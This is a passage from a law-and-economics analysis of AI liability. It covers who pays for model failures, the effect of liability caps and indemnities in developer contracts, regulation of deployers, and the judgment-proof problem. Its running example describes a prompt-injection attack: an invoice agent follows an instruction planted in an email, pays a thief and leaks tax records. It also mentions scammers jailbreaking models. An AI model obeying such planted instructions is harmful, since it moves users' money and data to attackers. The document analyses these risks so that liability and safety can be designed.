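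A developer with more customers has more reason to invest, because the research costs the same however many deployers use the model. With 20 deployers instead of ten, the research in the running example would save them $6 million, and a developer that captured half of that would pay for it. Tsoy finds that a provider with enough customers may invest so much that its customers don't need to do any safety training. The largest developers have far more than 20 business customers, so they probably fund the research with the most obvious benefits. But a larger market also justifies more ambitious research, and a developer that receives only part of the benefit will still stop investing too early.

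Competition gives deployers another reason to pay for safety. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. That makes safety worth more to the deployer than to the industry, which gains nothing when customers move from one deployer to another. In Tsoy's model, competing deployers generally spend more on their own safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. They will also pay more for a safer model, which partly makes up for the provider's weak bargaining position. This is why Tsoy concludes only that the provider "may" invest too little. Maximising the industry's profit is also a low standard for safety, because that profit leaves out harm to outsiders.

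The form of the fee also affects how much developers invest in safety. A fee per token restrains use better than a subscription, but Tsoy finds that providers earn more and invest more in safety when they charge subscriptions, because a fee per token makes firms produce less and so shrinks the benefit that providers and firms divide. A developer therefore can't use a single simple fee both to restrain use and to collect as much as possible for its research.

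In this theory, rival providers and freely available models force a provider to lower its fee, because they give each firm a better alternative if negotiations fail. But the fee falls by the same amount whether or not the provider improves its model, so the provider still receives the same share of the gain from any improvement, assuming it earns enough to stay in business. If a firm switches to a free model, it loses the benefit of the provider's training, and Tsoy finds that total investment in the firm's safety is then generally lower.

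### Why deployers don't pay for the research together

If the developer can't recover the cost of the research through its ordinary fees, the deployers could fund it. With controls in place, the research saves each deployer $300,000 a year, so none would pay $2 million for it alone, but together they save $3 million. If each contributed $200,000, the developer would cover its costs and every deployer would be $100,000 better off.

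But once the developer has improved the model, every customer benefits, including those that didn't contribute. Seven deployers could fund the research, since together they save $2.1 million. Each deployer can therefore hope to be one of the three that pay nothing, which economists call free-riding. If more than three hold out, the research doesn't happen. Tsoy finds the same problem in the general model. When the provider invests less than would suit the industry, the firms would collectively be willing to pay it to invest more, but they don't end up doing so when each negotiates its fee separately.

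The developer could promise to do the research only if all ten deployers contributed. A deployer that refused would then lose its $300,000 saving. But if nine agreed and one held out, the developer could ask the nine for another $25,000 each and go ahead, and each of them would still be better off than without the research. The tenth deployer knows this, so it has good reason to refuse to pay.

Selling the safer model separately at a higher price would be more effective. A deployer that didn't pay would keep the old model and its 5% attack success rate, so it couldn't free-ride. Each deployer would pay up to $300,000 for the upgrade, provided it could verify the improvement and couldn't bargain the price down too far. But the developer would have to keep selling a model it knew how to make safer. Anyone injured by the old model could point to the new one as proof that a reasonable alternative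 design existed.

Deployers can also free-ride on each other's precautions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that a company that carefully verifies its AI's work bears the whole cost but creates tools, precedents and knowledge that other companies can use. For example, if a bank discovered a new kind of prompt injection and published a filter that blocks it, its competitors would be safer without having spent anything. The problem is worse when deployers bear only part of the harm they cause, and their effort shrinks towards zero as that part does.

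Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider's safety work and fund part of the subsidy by taxing the provider and its customers. In the running example, a tax of $200,000 on each deployer would pay for the research and leave every deployer better off, including those that would have held out. But the government would have to know which research was worth funding, and courts face much the same problem under negligence.

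### When liability only changes the fee

If deployers bear all the losses, a new law might shift some of them to the developer. Tsoy finds that this would change neither side's investment or profit, because the developer would raise its fees by the amount of its new liability. In the running example with both precautions in place, a deployer loses 20 cents per task. If the developer became liable for half of that, it would raise the fee by 10 cents, and the deployer would pay the same in total.

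Tsoy gets this result by letting the developer and each customer negotiate over the customer's own safety investment along with the fee, because a liable developer wants its customers to be careful. De Chiara and colleagues doubt that such terms are practical when nobody can easily prove that a customer checked the AI's output. If the developer can't control its customers' care by contract, shifting liability to the developer will make them less careful. And if customers can't see how safe the model is, the shift gives the developer a new reason to invest in safety. The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different things about what each side can observe. Tsoy's setting is closer to a large contract between a developer and a bank, while De Chiara and colleagues' is closer to a small firm signing up online.

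In Tsoy's model, liability for losses that neither side was paying before, such as harm to strangers, changes the fee and also affects investment in two ways. The provider and its customers have more to gain from preventing accidents, so they invest more. But their business also becomes less profitable, so they sell less and have less reason to invest in it. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the harm, and the second is stronger if most of the harm would remain even with perfect training.

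The gap between the best and worst models is wide, so investment can reduce most of the harm from at least the worst ones, even if their vulnerabilities can't be fully fixed. Liability for harm to strangers should make the developers of those models invest more. It might have little effect on a developer that already uses the best known methods, unless more research would improve them.

### When rules for deployers make the developer do less

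A government might prefer to regulate deployers, since they decide what AI is used for. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak safety rule on deployers can make the final product less safe.

In their simplest model, a developer brings an AI system to some level of safety, and a deployer then adds more. Customers pay 1 for each unit of safety in the finished product, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms agree in advance to split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 units of safety. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each firm earns a profit of 0.1875.

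Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.38. The product is already safer than that, but the developer can now spend nothing on safety and let the deployer reach 0.38 alone. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.19, but it saves the 0.0625 it spent on safety, so its profit rises slightly to 0.19. The deployer's profit falls to about 0.05, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule therefore reduces the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.38. Before the rule, the developer couldn't have gained by spending nothing, because the deployer would have added only 0.25 of safety and both firms' revenue would have halved.

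The effect can be much smaller. In the example in Laufer and colleagues' proof, the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49, the two firms can renegotiate how they divide the revenue, and safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. But Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple model, some weak rule lowers safety whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue.

Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiation probably matters a great deal. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate the fee after the developer has invested. A deployer that has to meet a standard saves money if the AI is already close to meeting it, so it will pay the developer part of that saving. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree in advance how to divide the revenue, and the developer gets no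 reward for reducing the deployer's work. A company that compares finished models before buying is closer to Tsoy's model, while one that signs a long fixed-price contract before the developer has trained the next version is closer to Laufer and colleagues'.

Laufer and colleagues study regulation, not liability, but a negligence rule that applied only to deployers might have a similar effect if courts judged the safety of the finished product. A developer could leave deployers to meet the legal standard, because only they would be liable if the product fell short.

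Requirements for both firms work much better in this model. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the deployer has to reach 1, the product is twice as safe as it would be without regulation, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms prefer this outcome, but neither could trust the other to do its part without a rule, because each pays the full cost of the safety it adds and receives only half of the extra revenue.

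## How do AI contracts move losses between developers, deployers and users?

A developer and a deployer that can't trust each other to spend money on safety could sign a contract in which each pays for the failures it could have prevented. Developers' standard contracts instead leave nearly all the losses from model errors with the customer, and offer generous protection only against intellectual property lawsuits. Big customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but those contracts are mostly confidential.

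### Warranties, disclaimers and caps

Businesses that build on Claude accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Under the terms in force in November 2026, Anthropic provides the model "as is" and disclaims any warranty that its output is accurate, complete or free of errors. The customer must decide whether a person should review the output and warn its own users to check factual claims independently. Neither side can recover lost profits, lost data or other indirect losses from the other. The terms cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, even if the damage was foreseeable.

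OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 gave customers slightly more protection. It also capped liability at 12 months of fees, but the cap did not apply to deliberate misconduct or gross negligence (an extreme lack of care), and OpenAI promised that its services would work largely as documented. A January 2026 version has replaced this agreement and keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms.

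A warranty that a product will match its documentation gives customers little protection against a weakness the developer has documented. If the documentation states that an agent may follow planted instructions, an agent that follows them is working as documented. Few vendors offer even this warranty. State of AI, a website that compiles industry statistics, cites a March 2025 survey by the contract-rating company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, in which 17% of AI contracts included the warranty and 88% of vendors capped their own liability.

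Google and Microsoft also warn customers about errors. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes earlier terms in which Google warned that its office AI tools might produce inaccurate or offensive output, and that the output wasn't meant to satisfy a customer's legal obligations. In its October 2025 terms for the consumer Copilot, Microsoft said the product was for entertainment only and told people not to rely on it for important advice.

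Customers get less protection for products still in testing, and many agent features are first released that way. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap the company's liability for a beta service at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepted no liability for beta services.

Individuals sign different contracts from businesses. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) exclude liability even for direct damages where the law allows, and cap any remaining liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the cap at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is higher. The highest cap is in OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, which covers customers that handle patient data. The table shows each cap in dollars for a business that pays $100,000 a year or a person who pays $20 a month.

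| Contract | Cap | Most the customer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | $100,000 |
| Anthropic, beta services | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower | $1,000 |
| OpenAI, business | 12 months' fees | $100,000 |
| OpenAI, patient data | $1 million or three times 12 months' fees, whichever is higher | $1 million |
| Anthropic, consumer | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is higher | $120 |
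| OpenAI, consumer | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is higher | $240 |

### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) mentions prompt injection. OpenAI's terms do have a section on agents, which OpenAI calls "dots", and ConductAtlas dates this section to 30 September 2026. Under this section, users decide what access and authority to give an agent and are responsible for the actions it takes "on your behalf". They must also set limits, review what the agent does and supervise it as closely as the stakes require. If an agent makes a wrong payment, OpenAI tells the user to raise it promptly with the bank or payment provider.

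A user whose agent paid a thief could argue that the agent was acting on the thief's behalf. Courts often read an ambiguous standard contract against the company that wrote it, which would help the user. Anthropic's business contract tries to prevent this by providing that neither side counts as the drafter. Its consumer contract makes users responsible for all of Claude's actions and has them acknowledge that those actions may not turn out as they intended. American law limits what consumers lose to unauthorised transfers, but a bank could refuse to reimburse the user by arguing that a person who gives an agent access to an account authorises whatever the agent does with it.

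These duties make sense for permissions, which only the customer can set, but less sense for hidden instructions, which a user can't see. A duty to supervise won't prevent attacks that use them, though it may determine who pays for the losses.

### Why copyright claims get better cover

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. If someone sues a paying customer because Claude's training data or output infringed their intellectual property, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment, and the liability cap doesn't apply. Anthropic introduced this indemnity in late 2023, after Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Adobe and others had introduced theirs (JD Supra, *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*). Google Cloud offers one indemnity for its training data and another for what its models generate. In the survey that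 State of AI cites, a third of AI vendors offered this kind of indemnity.

The exclusions are broad. Anthropic won't pay if the claim arises from combining its output with technology or content from elsewhere, which nearly every deployer does. Under terms reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, Google covers only paid use and withdraws cover from customers who keep using an output after the rights holder complains. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its customers even this limited cover for a hallucination or a hijacked agent.

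Control over the risk can't fully explain the difference. It is reasonable for the developer to take responsibility for a model's training data because customers can't inspect it, but customers also can't retrain the model to resist planted instructions.

Moral hazard explains more, since a deployer with full cover for prompt injection would have less reason to restrict its agent's permissions. Developers have the same problem with copyright, because a customer could ask a model to reproduce a bestseller, but they deal with it by attaching conditions to the indemnity. OpenAI won't pay if the customer disabled or ignored its filtering or safety features, or should have known that the output infringed. Microsoft requires customers to use its built-in filters. These terms are close to the conditional liability that De Chiara and colleagues analysed, under which the developer pays only if the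 customer took care. An indemnity for prompt injection could require narrow permissions and complete logs, although these would be harder to verify than whether a filter was on.

Another possible reason is that customers could exaggerate their own losses, whereas a copyright claim comes from an outsider who has to win in court or reach a settlement. That would justify refusing to cover money that a deployer says its agent lost, but not refusing to cover a suit by a stranger whose records leaked.

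Explanations based on cost and control of the lawsuit fit the terms better. Rights holders have mostly sued developers, so promising to defend customers has probably cost developers little. If a customer were sued over training data and defended itself badly, the judgment could threaten the developer's whole business. The developer therefore has its own reason to take over the case, as Anthropic's terms entitle it to do. A lawsuit over a hijacked agent, by contrast, would depend largely on the permissions one deployer had given the agent. In the running example, each of ten deployers suffers 20 to 50 successful attacks a year, so the developer would have to pay every year if it covered such attacks.

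These contracts give developers more incentive to avoid infringing training data than to prevent prompt injection, because their liability to customers is unlimited for the first and capped for the second, if they are liable for it at all. Investors share this exposure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, is for an initial public offering, and the new shareholders will own part of a company whose copyright promises to customers have no upper limit.

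### One loss, followed down the chain

Suppose an accounting-software company builds an invoice agent on a developer's model and sells it to small businesses. A building firm tells the agent to pay a supplier $20,000. An email in the firm's inbox contains a planted instruction to use new bank details. The agent follows it and pays a thief, and the building firm still owes the supplier the full amount.

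The firm first turns to the software company, whose terms probably resemble the developer's. For example, IPsoft, which sells automation software, disclaims any guarantee that its AI features' output is accurate, advises customers to verify all of it, and applies the liability limits from its main contract. It also excludes claims that output infringes someone's rights, so it doesn't pass on the copyright protection that developers offer.

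Some deployers bind their customers directly to the developer's terms. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* found a clause in three software contracts under which the buyer also accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, including the warning not to rely on factual claims without checking them. A building firm that signed such a contract would have agreed to Anthropic's liability cap. If the cap equals the fees the firm itself paid to Anthropic, it might be zero, because the firm never paid Anthropic directly.

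If the building firm recovered anything from the software company, the software company could try to recover that amount from the developer. The software company would have to overcome the "as is" disclaimer and then argue that the stolen money was a direct loss. Even then, it could collect no more than a year's fees in total for all its customers' claims. Most likely, the building firm bears the whole $20,000. It is the party least able to judge the model, and it had no control over the model's training or the agent's design.

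Suppose the same instruction also makes the agent send the thief a subcontractor's tax records, and the subcontractor spends $20,000 dealing with the resulting fraud. The subcontractor signed nothing, so no cap or disclaimer limits its claim. It can sue the building firm, the software company or the developer, but it must prove carelessness, and the economic-loss rule may bar the claim.

Even if the subcontractor wins against the developer, the developer may be able to pass the loss to its customer, because customers give indemnities too. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required a deployer to cover any third party's claim related to its application or to the content that passed through the application. Anthropic's business customers must cover claims related to their "inputs", meaning whatever they or their users submit to the model. The software company's product submitted the thief's email to the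 model, so Anthropic could argue that the email was an input. The cap doesn't apply to these indemnities, so the software company might owe Anthropic far more than Anthropic could owe it for the same event.

Anthropic's customers don't have to indemnify it to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or "violations of law". The list doesn't mention negligence, but California courts are reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence unless the contract clearly says so. So a customer would have a decent defence if the claimant had proved that Anthropic was negligent, but a weaker one if Anthropic had been held strictly liable, without a finding of fault. A law that made developers strictly liable to third parties could therefore leave the cost with deployers unless it also restricted these indemnities.

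Individuals can be in the same position. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover claims arising from their use of Claude or from Claude's actions. OpenAI requires this only of businesses.

### How a cap removes the incentive

Suppose the developer in the running example were liable to its deployers for every successful attack, with no disclaimers, but only up to a cap of one year's fees, which is $100,000 for each deployer. If a deployer loses D in a year and the cap is C, the developer owes the smaller of D and C.

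| Precautions | Losses per deployer | Developer owes per deployer | Developer owes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1m |
| Controls only | $500,000 | $100,000 | $1m |
| Both | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1m |

The research would cost the developer $2 million and prevent $3 million of losses, but it wouldn't reduce what the developer owes. With controls in place, the developer saves money only if it gets the attack success rate below 1%, because losses then fall below $100,000 per deployer. It therefore has no financial incentive to reduce losses above that amount, where most of the harm is.

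A cap weakens the developer's incentive nearly as much when losses are rare and large. Suppose each deployer instead has a 5% chance each year of one $10 million theft, and the research would cut that to 2%. The average annual loss is still $500,000, and the research still prevents $300,000 of it. But the cap limits the developer's payment for a theft to $100,000, so the research saves the developer an average of only $3,000 a year per deployer, or 1% of the loss it prevents.

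These caps can't be the main reason developers pay so little. If the developer in the table owed each deployer $100,000 a year, it would refund all its fees and have to raise prices or close. Real developers can sell on these terms because such losses are less common than in the example, or because the disclaimers defeat most claims before the cap matters. Raising the caps without changing the disclaimers would have little effect on what developers pay.

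If the developer were liable in the first place, though, a higher cap would make a large difference. With OpenAI's cap for patient data, the limit in the example would be $1 million per deployer. Losses would stay below that, so the research would save the developer the full $3 million and be worth doing. The developer would then spend $2 million on research and $2 million on damages, $3 million more than under the lower cap. If it passed on the whole increase, fees would rise by 30 cents a task. Deployers would still save 10 cents a task overall, because they would no longer bear the 40 cents in losses that the lower cap left with them. They would also have to keep their controls in place, which the contract could require, just as OpenAI's copyright indemnity requires safety features.

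### The case for caps

A developer charges the same fee whether its model sorts newsletters or approves million-dollar payments, and it often can't tell which a customer is doing. Without a cap on its liability, it would have to charge all customers for losses from payment approvals. The newsletter business would then pay for risks it doesn't create and might stop using AI. Anthropic tells consumers that it wouldn't offer its services on these terms without the liability limits, which is believable for a $20 subscription.

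Contract law has long limited liability in a similar way. In the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*, a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill would stop. The mill owner did know, and could have kept a spare shaft or paid for a faster service. A deployer likewise knows what its agent can access, and can restrict the agent, buy insurance or negotiate a higher cap on the developer's liability.

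Developers can also limit their exposure by banning dangerous uses. ConductAtlas recorded a change to Google Cloud's terms in October 2026 that extended its ban on high-risk activities to customers' AI agents. A ban excludes deployers who would pay for the extra risk, but it is easier than pricing each deployer's risk.

This is a good argument for capping unusual losses that depend on the customer's business. It is much weaker for ordinary successful attacks, because the developer measures their frequency before each release. A cap on the developer's total liability for the year applies equally to 50 thefts of $20,000 and one freak loss of $1 million, though the developer could have predicted the thefts and prevented many of them. If the cap instead applied to each incident, at say $25,000, the developer would still pay for the ordinary thefts and have a reason to prevent them, while the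 deployer would bear most of any extraordinary loss.

### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

California law governs Anthropic's business contracts outside Europe and OpenAI's consumer terms. Under a California statute from 1872, no one can use a contract to escape responsibility for fraud, deliberate injury or breaking the law. In April 2025, the state's Supreme Court held that the statute invalidates not only complete exemptions but also caps on damages for deliberate injury, though businesses can still limit what they owe each other for an ordinary breach of contract. The same court decided in 2007 that a release signed by a parent couldn't excuse gross negligence at a city summer camp where a disabled girl had drowned.

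Neither decision does much about residual risk. A developer whose model follows 5% of planted instructions isn't deliberately injuring anyone, and is hardly showing an extreme lack of care if its competitors do no better. But a developer that ignored a cheap defence its rivals had used for years might lose the protection of its liability cap. Like the negligence rule, these exceptions mainly push the worst developers to catch up.

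Consumers have more protection. American courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided and imposed on someone with no real chance to negotiate. A person who clicked "I agree" will find this easier to show than a company with lawyers. Under a 1993 EU directive, unfair standard terms don't bind consumers, and the directive's list of suspect terms begins with those that limit liability for a customer's death or injury. Anthropic and OpenAI use separate contracts for Europeans.

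English law restricts liability caps between businesses too. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and requires other limits in its standard terms to be reasonable. But Anthropic's contracts with British business customers are under Irish law, so the Act may not apply to them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover a business's purely financial losses. These are the most common losses from a hijacked agent, so the cap on them will usually be enforceable.

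Courts will seldom rule on these liability caps, because Anthropic's business contract and OpenAI's consumer terms send most disputes to private arbitration and prohibit class actions. OpenAI lets consumers opt out of arbitration within 30 days and use small claims courts, but few people will hire a lawyer over a claim worth at most $240. An arbitrator's decision usually stays confidential and doesn't bind anyone else, so a deployer that defeats a cap does little to help other deployers.

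## What happens when the responsible party cannot pay?

A liability cap in a contract doesn't bind people outside the contract, but a firm's wealth limits what anyone can collect from it. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages it owes. Its victims aren't fully compensated, and a firm that expects this has less reason to be careful.

### Liability above a firm's assets

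Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because either one takes everything they have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, built this into the standard accident model. A strictly liable injurer normally minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. If its assets, y, are smaller than L, it instead minimises

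x + p(x)y,

and the part of the loss above y drops out of its decision.

Suppose an AI model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion failure, perhaps by disabling a payment network. The risk costs society an average of $50 million a year. If the developer has only $10 billion of assets, the risk costs it an average of $10 million a year. A safety measure that costs $20 million a year would halve the chance of the failure. It would save society $25 million a year but the developer only $5 million, so the developer doesn't adopt it.

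The developer has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. If a measure left the chance of failure unchanged but cut the damage from $50 billion to $20 billion, society would save $30 million a year on average, but the developer would save nothing because it would lose its $10 billion either way.

Judgment-proof firms also do too much of the risky activity. Shavell's example is an electric company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The AI developer's fees likewise have to cover only $10 million of the $50 million, so its customers use the model for tasks that aren't worth the danger.

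### Negligence works better for known precautions

Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so a firm with limited assets has more reason to take care than it would under strict liability. Suppose courts require the $20 million measure. A developer that skips it faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything. Taking the measure eliminates the developer's expected payment, whereas under strict liability it would only halve it.

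| Developer's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does it pay $20m for the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $5m | $10m | No |
| $30bn | $15m | $30m | Only under negligence |
| $50bn | $25m | $50m | Yes |

The measure becomes worthwhile at $20 billion of assets under negligence and at $40 billion under strict liability. Shavell proves a general version of this result. Under strict liability, the poorest injurers take no care, and care rises gradually with assets. Under negligence, poor injurers ignore the legal standard and behave as they would under strict liability, but they switch to the best level of care once their assets pass a threshold that is still below the possible loss.

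This advantage depends on a careless developer having to pay for every failure. If a court could tell which failures the measure would have prevented, the developer would pay for only those, and its incentive would be the same as under strict liability. If the court couldn't tell, the developer might pay nothing, because the measure only halves the risk and no victim could show that leaving it out was more likely than not the cause of their harm.

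Ramakrishnan relies on the insolvency argument to favor negligence for AI developers. In one example, a developer with $5 billion of assets has a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. The risk of that harm is 2% without safeguards, and spending $10 million cuts it to 1%, $50 million to 0.5% and $200 million to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the more expensive options, depending on how closely the court's view of reasonable care follows the reduction in risk.

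The figures support this for the $50 million option but not for the $200 million one. Under strict liability, the developer spends $10 million and expects to lose another $50 million. If a court requires the $50 million option, the developer complies, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But if the court requires the $200 million option, which is best for society, the developer ignores the standard and spends only $10 million, because escaping liability entirely is worth at most $100 million to it, or 2% of its assets. A stricter standard can therefore lead a poor developer to spend less on safety.

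Negligence has no such advantage for research that courts don't count as reasonable care. If the $20 million pays for a search for a new defence, a developer that already uses the known defences saves nothing under negligence, however rich it is. Under strict liability, the research saves $5 million a year for a developer with $10 billion of assets, and a developer with more than $40 billion would pay for it.

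Beard (1990) pointed out that limited assets can also make care cheaper. If an accident would bankrupt a firm, its remaining cash would go to the victims, so part of any money it spends on safety beforehand effectively comes from them. Such a firm might even take too much care. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon 1997) replies that owners would pay themselves the spare cash as dividends before an accident could take it. This reply may not fit fast-growing AI companies, which often keep their cash. But the discount on safety spending equals the chance of the accident. At a 1-in-1,000 risk, a dollar of safety effectively costs the firm 99.9 cents, so the saving is too small to matter.

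### Making the developer pay the shortfall

Deployers are often much poorer than developers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal services a classic judgment-proof problem, because many providers are young companies with little money to pay damages. Their customers often use AI because they can't afford a lawyer, so they would also struggle to sue.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study products whose users can hurt other people, such as guns and cars. The manufacturer decides how safe to make the product, and the user decides how carefully to use it. If users can pay for all the harm they cause, the best rule is to hold only them liable. They will then use the product carefully, pay extra for a safer one, and buy it only when its benefits exceed its full cost. This result assumes that buyers can see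 how safe the product is, which buyers of AI models often can't.

Hay and Spier find that when users can't pay in full for the harm they cause, the best strict liability rule makes them pay up to the limit of their wealth and makes the manufacturer pay the rest. Applied to AI, the deployer or user would pay first, and the developer would have residual liability for whatever they couldn't pay.

Suppose a small deployer has $1 million of assets and a 1% chance each year that its agent causes $5 million of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, but if the deployer alone is liable, it expects to pay only $10,000. If the developer could improve the model so that the chance of harm halved, society would save $25,000, but the deployer would pay only $5,000 extra for the improvement. Under residual developer liability, the developer pays what the deployer cannot, an expected $40,000.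 The improvement would then save the developer $20,000 and the deployer $5,000, so the two firms together would gain the full $25,000. The developer would also add its expected payment to its fee, so the deployer would face the full cost of running the agent.

The deployer would still take too little care. Controls that halved the chance of harm would save society $25,000 but save the deployer only $5,000, so it wouldn't buy them for $8,000. It would buy them for $3,000, though, which it would have no reason to do if the developer paid for all the harm.

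Existing contracts sometimes have a similar effect by accident. Developers require business customers to cover certain claims by outsiders, but a bankrupt customer can pay little, so a developer that loses such a suit would bear the shortfall. The rule would matter most for victims who currently have no claim against the developer.

Anonymous users are judgment-proof in practice, however much money they have. Hay and Spier note that their results are similar if users are rich but unlikely to be held responsible. If a scammer jailbreaks a model under a false name, the residual rule makes the developer pay all the damages. This gives the developer a reason to strengthen its safeguards, which the scammer would never pay for. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people with too little money to fear a lawsuit. Prison may deter a penniless user whom the police can identify, but it does much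 less to deter an untraceable one.

### What goes wrong when users differ

Residual liability can make a product too expensive for harmless users. In an example from Hay and Spier, a product costs $10 to make, 99% of buyers harm nobody, and the other 1% each cause $300 of harm and can't pay for any of it. Harmless buyers value the product at $12.99 and harmful ones at $310.01. If the manufacturer isn't liable, competition sets the price at $10 and everyone buys. Each harmless buyer gains $2.99, and each harmful purchase is worth a penny more to the buyer than the $310 it costs society.

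If the manufacturer must cover the harm that users cannot pay for, its average cost rises to $13 and the harmless buyers leave. Only the harmful buyers remain, so the price rises to $310, and society loses nearly all the benefit of the product. The same could happen to an AI subscription, since a scammer who expects to steal thousands of dollars may accept a price increase that drives students away. But if harmful users are more sensitive to price, they leave first, and this residual liability does better than making only users liable.

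The manufacturer in the example can't tell the two groups apart, but an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor use, check identities and close accounts. If it excluded the harmful 1%, the price could stay at $10, and society would lose one penny per excluded buyer. Residual liability would give developers a reason to exclude harmful users, although some would exclude harmless ones by mistake.

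Another problem arises when manufacturers can't tell which buyers are solvent. If everyone pays the same price, solvent buyers pay for the damages that insolvent buyers can't cover, as well as for any harm they cause themselves. Competing manufacturers therefore offer solvent buyers a safer product without that surcharge. To stop insolvent buyers from choosing it too, they must make it safer, and so more expensive, than is worthwhile. A bank might pay for a model with safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent, to avoid subsidising careless start-ups. Hay and Spier find that residual liability is still better than making users alone liable if enough buyers are insolvent. Developers could reduce the problem by checking business customers' accounts, though they can't easily do this for individuals.

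It is also unclear how many suppliers should share the shortfall. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made from fertiliser and diesel fuel, which he carried in a rented truck. Hay and Spier ask whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the truck company should all have to pay. An attack by an AI agent might similarly involve a model developer, a toolmaker and a cloud provider. If each paid a third of the damages, the developer would have only a third of the incentive to improve the model, even if nobody else could prevent the attack.

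### Becoming judgment-proof on purpose

Some firms arrange their finances so that victims can't collect. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes New York taxi owners who carried little insurance and borrowed heavily against their medallions, the city permits then worth about $275,000 each. When an injured pedestrian won in court, the lenders often had first claim on the permit. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with only two or three permits each.

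In Che and Spier's simplified version, an owner borrows $300 to buy a permit and earns $200 from the taxi. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. Its chance is 20%, or 10% if the owner takes care, which costs the equivalent of $18 in effort. If the lender has first claim on the permit, the owner still has $200 to lose in an accident. Care then saves the owner $20 on average, more than the $18 it costs, so the owner is careful. But the owner can also borrow $200 against the taxi's earnings and spend it. The owner then has nothing to lose in an accident and stops being careful.

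Putting victims ahead of lenders can reduce the owner's incentive to take care. The lender risks losing the permit to a victim, so it demands about $333 in repayment for a $300 loan. The owner then has only $167 to lose, so taking care would save $16.70, less than the $18 it costs. Che and Spier therefore recommend giving lenders priority only up to the amount that the business needs to start.

Shipping companies reacted in similar ways to the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. According to van ’t Veld and colleagues, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would reduce American oil shipments in vessels they owned or managed. Refiners began to avoid owning oil until it reached their plants. One Texas trader offered to own the oil during the voyage, and so bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel.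 The share of ocean-going tankers in American trade that belonged to single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991. Part of this rise probably came before the Act became law in August 1990.

Van ’t Veld and colleagues also show that liability can give small firms an advantage. If large firms are no better at production or accident prevention, a small firm has lower costs because bankruptcy lets it leave more of its damages unpaid. A small, poorly funded company could similarly charge less to run risky AI agents than a large company that would have to pay its victims in full.

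A large company could achieve the same result by running the agents through a subsidiary with few assets, because shareholders, including parent companies, generally don't have to pay a corporation's debts. Courts sometimes make exceptions, but in a 1966 New York taxi case that Che and Spier cite, the court refused to make one merely because the company had too little money. A subsidiary protects a deployer more easily than a developer, because the company that trained a model can still be sued for its own carelessness no matter who runs the agent.

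Granting legal personhood to AI systems could create another kind of defendant who cannot pay. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims might win judgments against AI systems that own nothing, while the companies that profit from them escape liability. Lawmakers could require insurance for such systems. Without it, each system would shield the company behind it much as a subsidiary with no assets does.

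### Developers beyond a court's reach

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run the models. Such a developer can't close the account of someone who misuses a model or add a new defence to copies already in circulation. If it charges nothing, it has no fees to cover expected damages. If it is abroad and has no assets in the victim's country, the victim may win a judgment but be unable to collect it.

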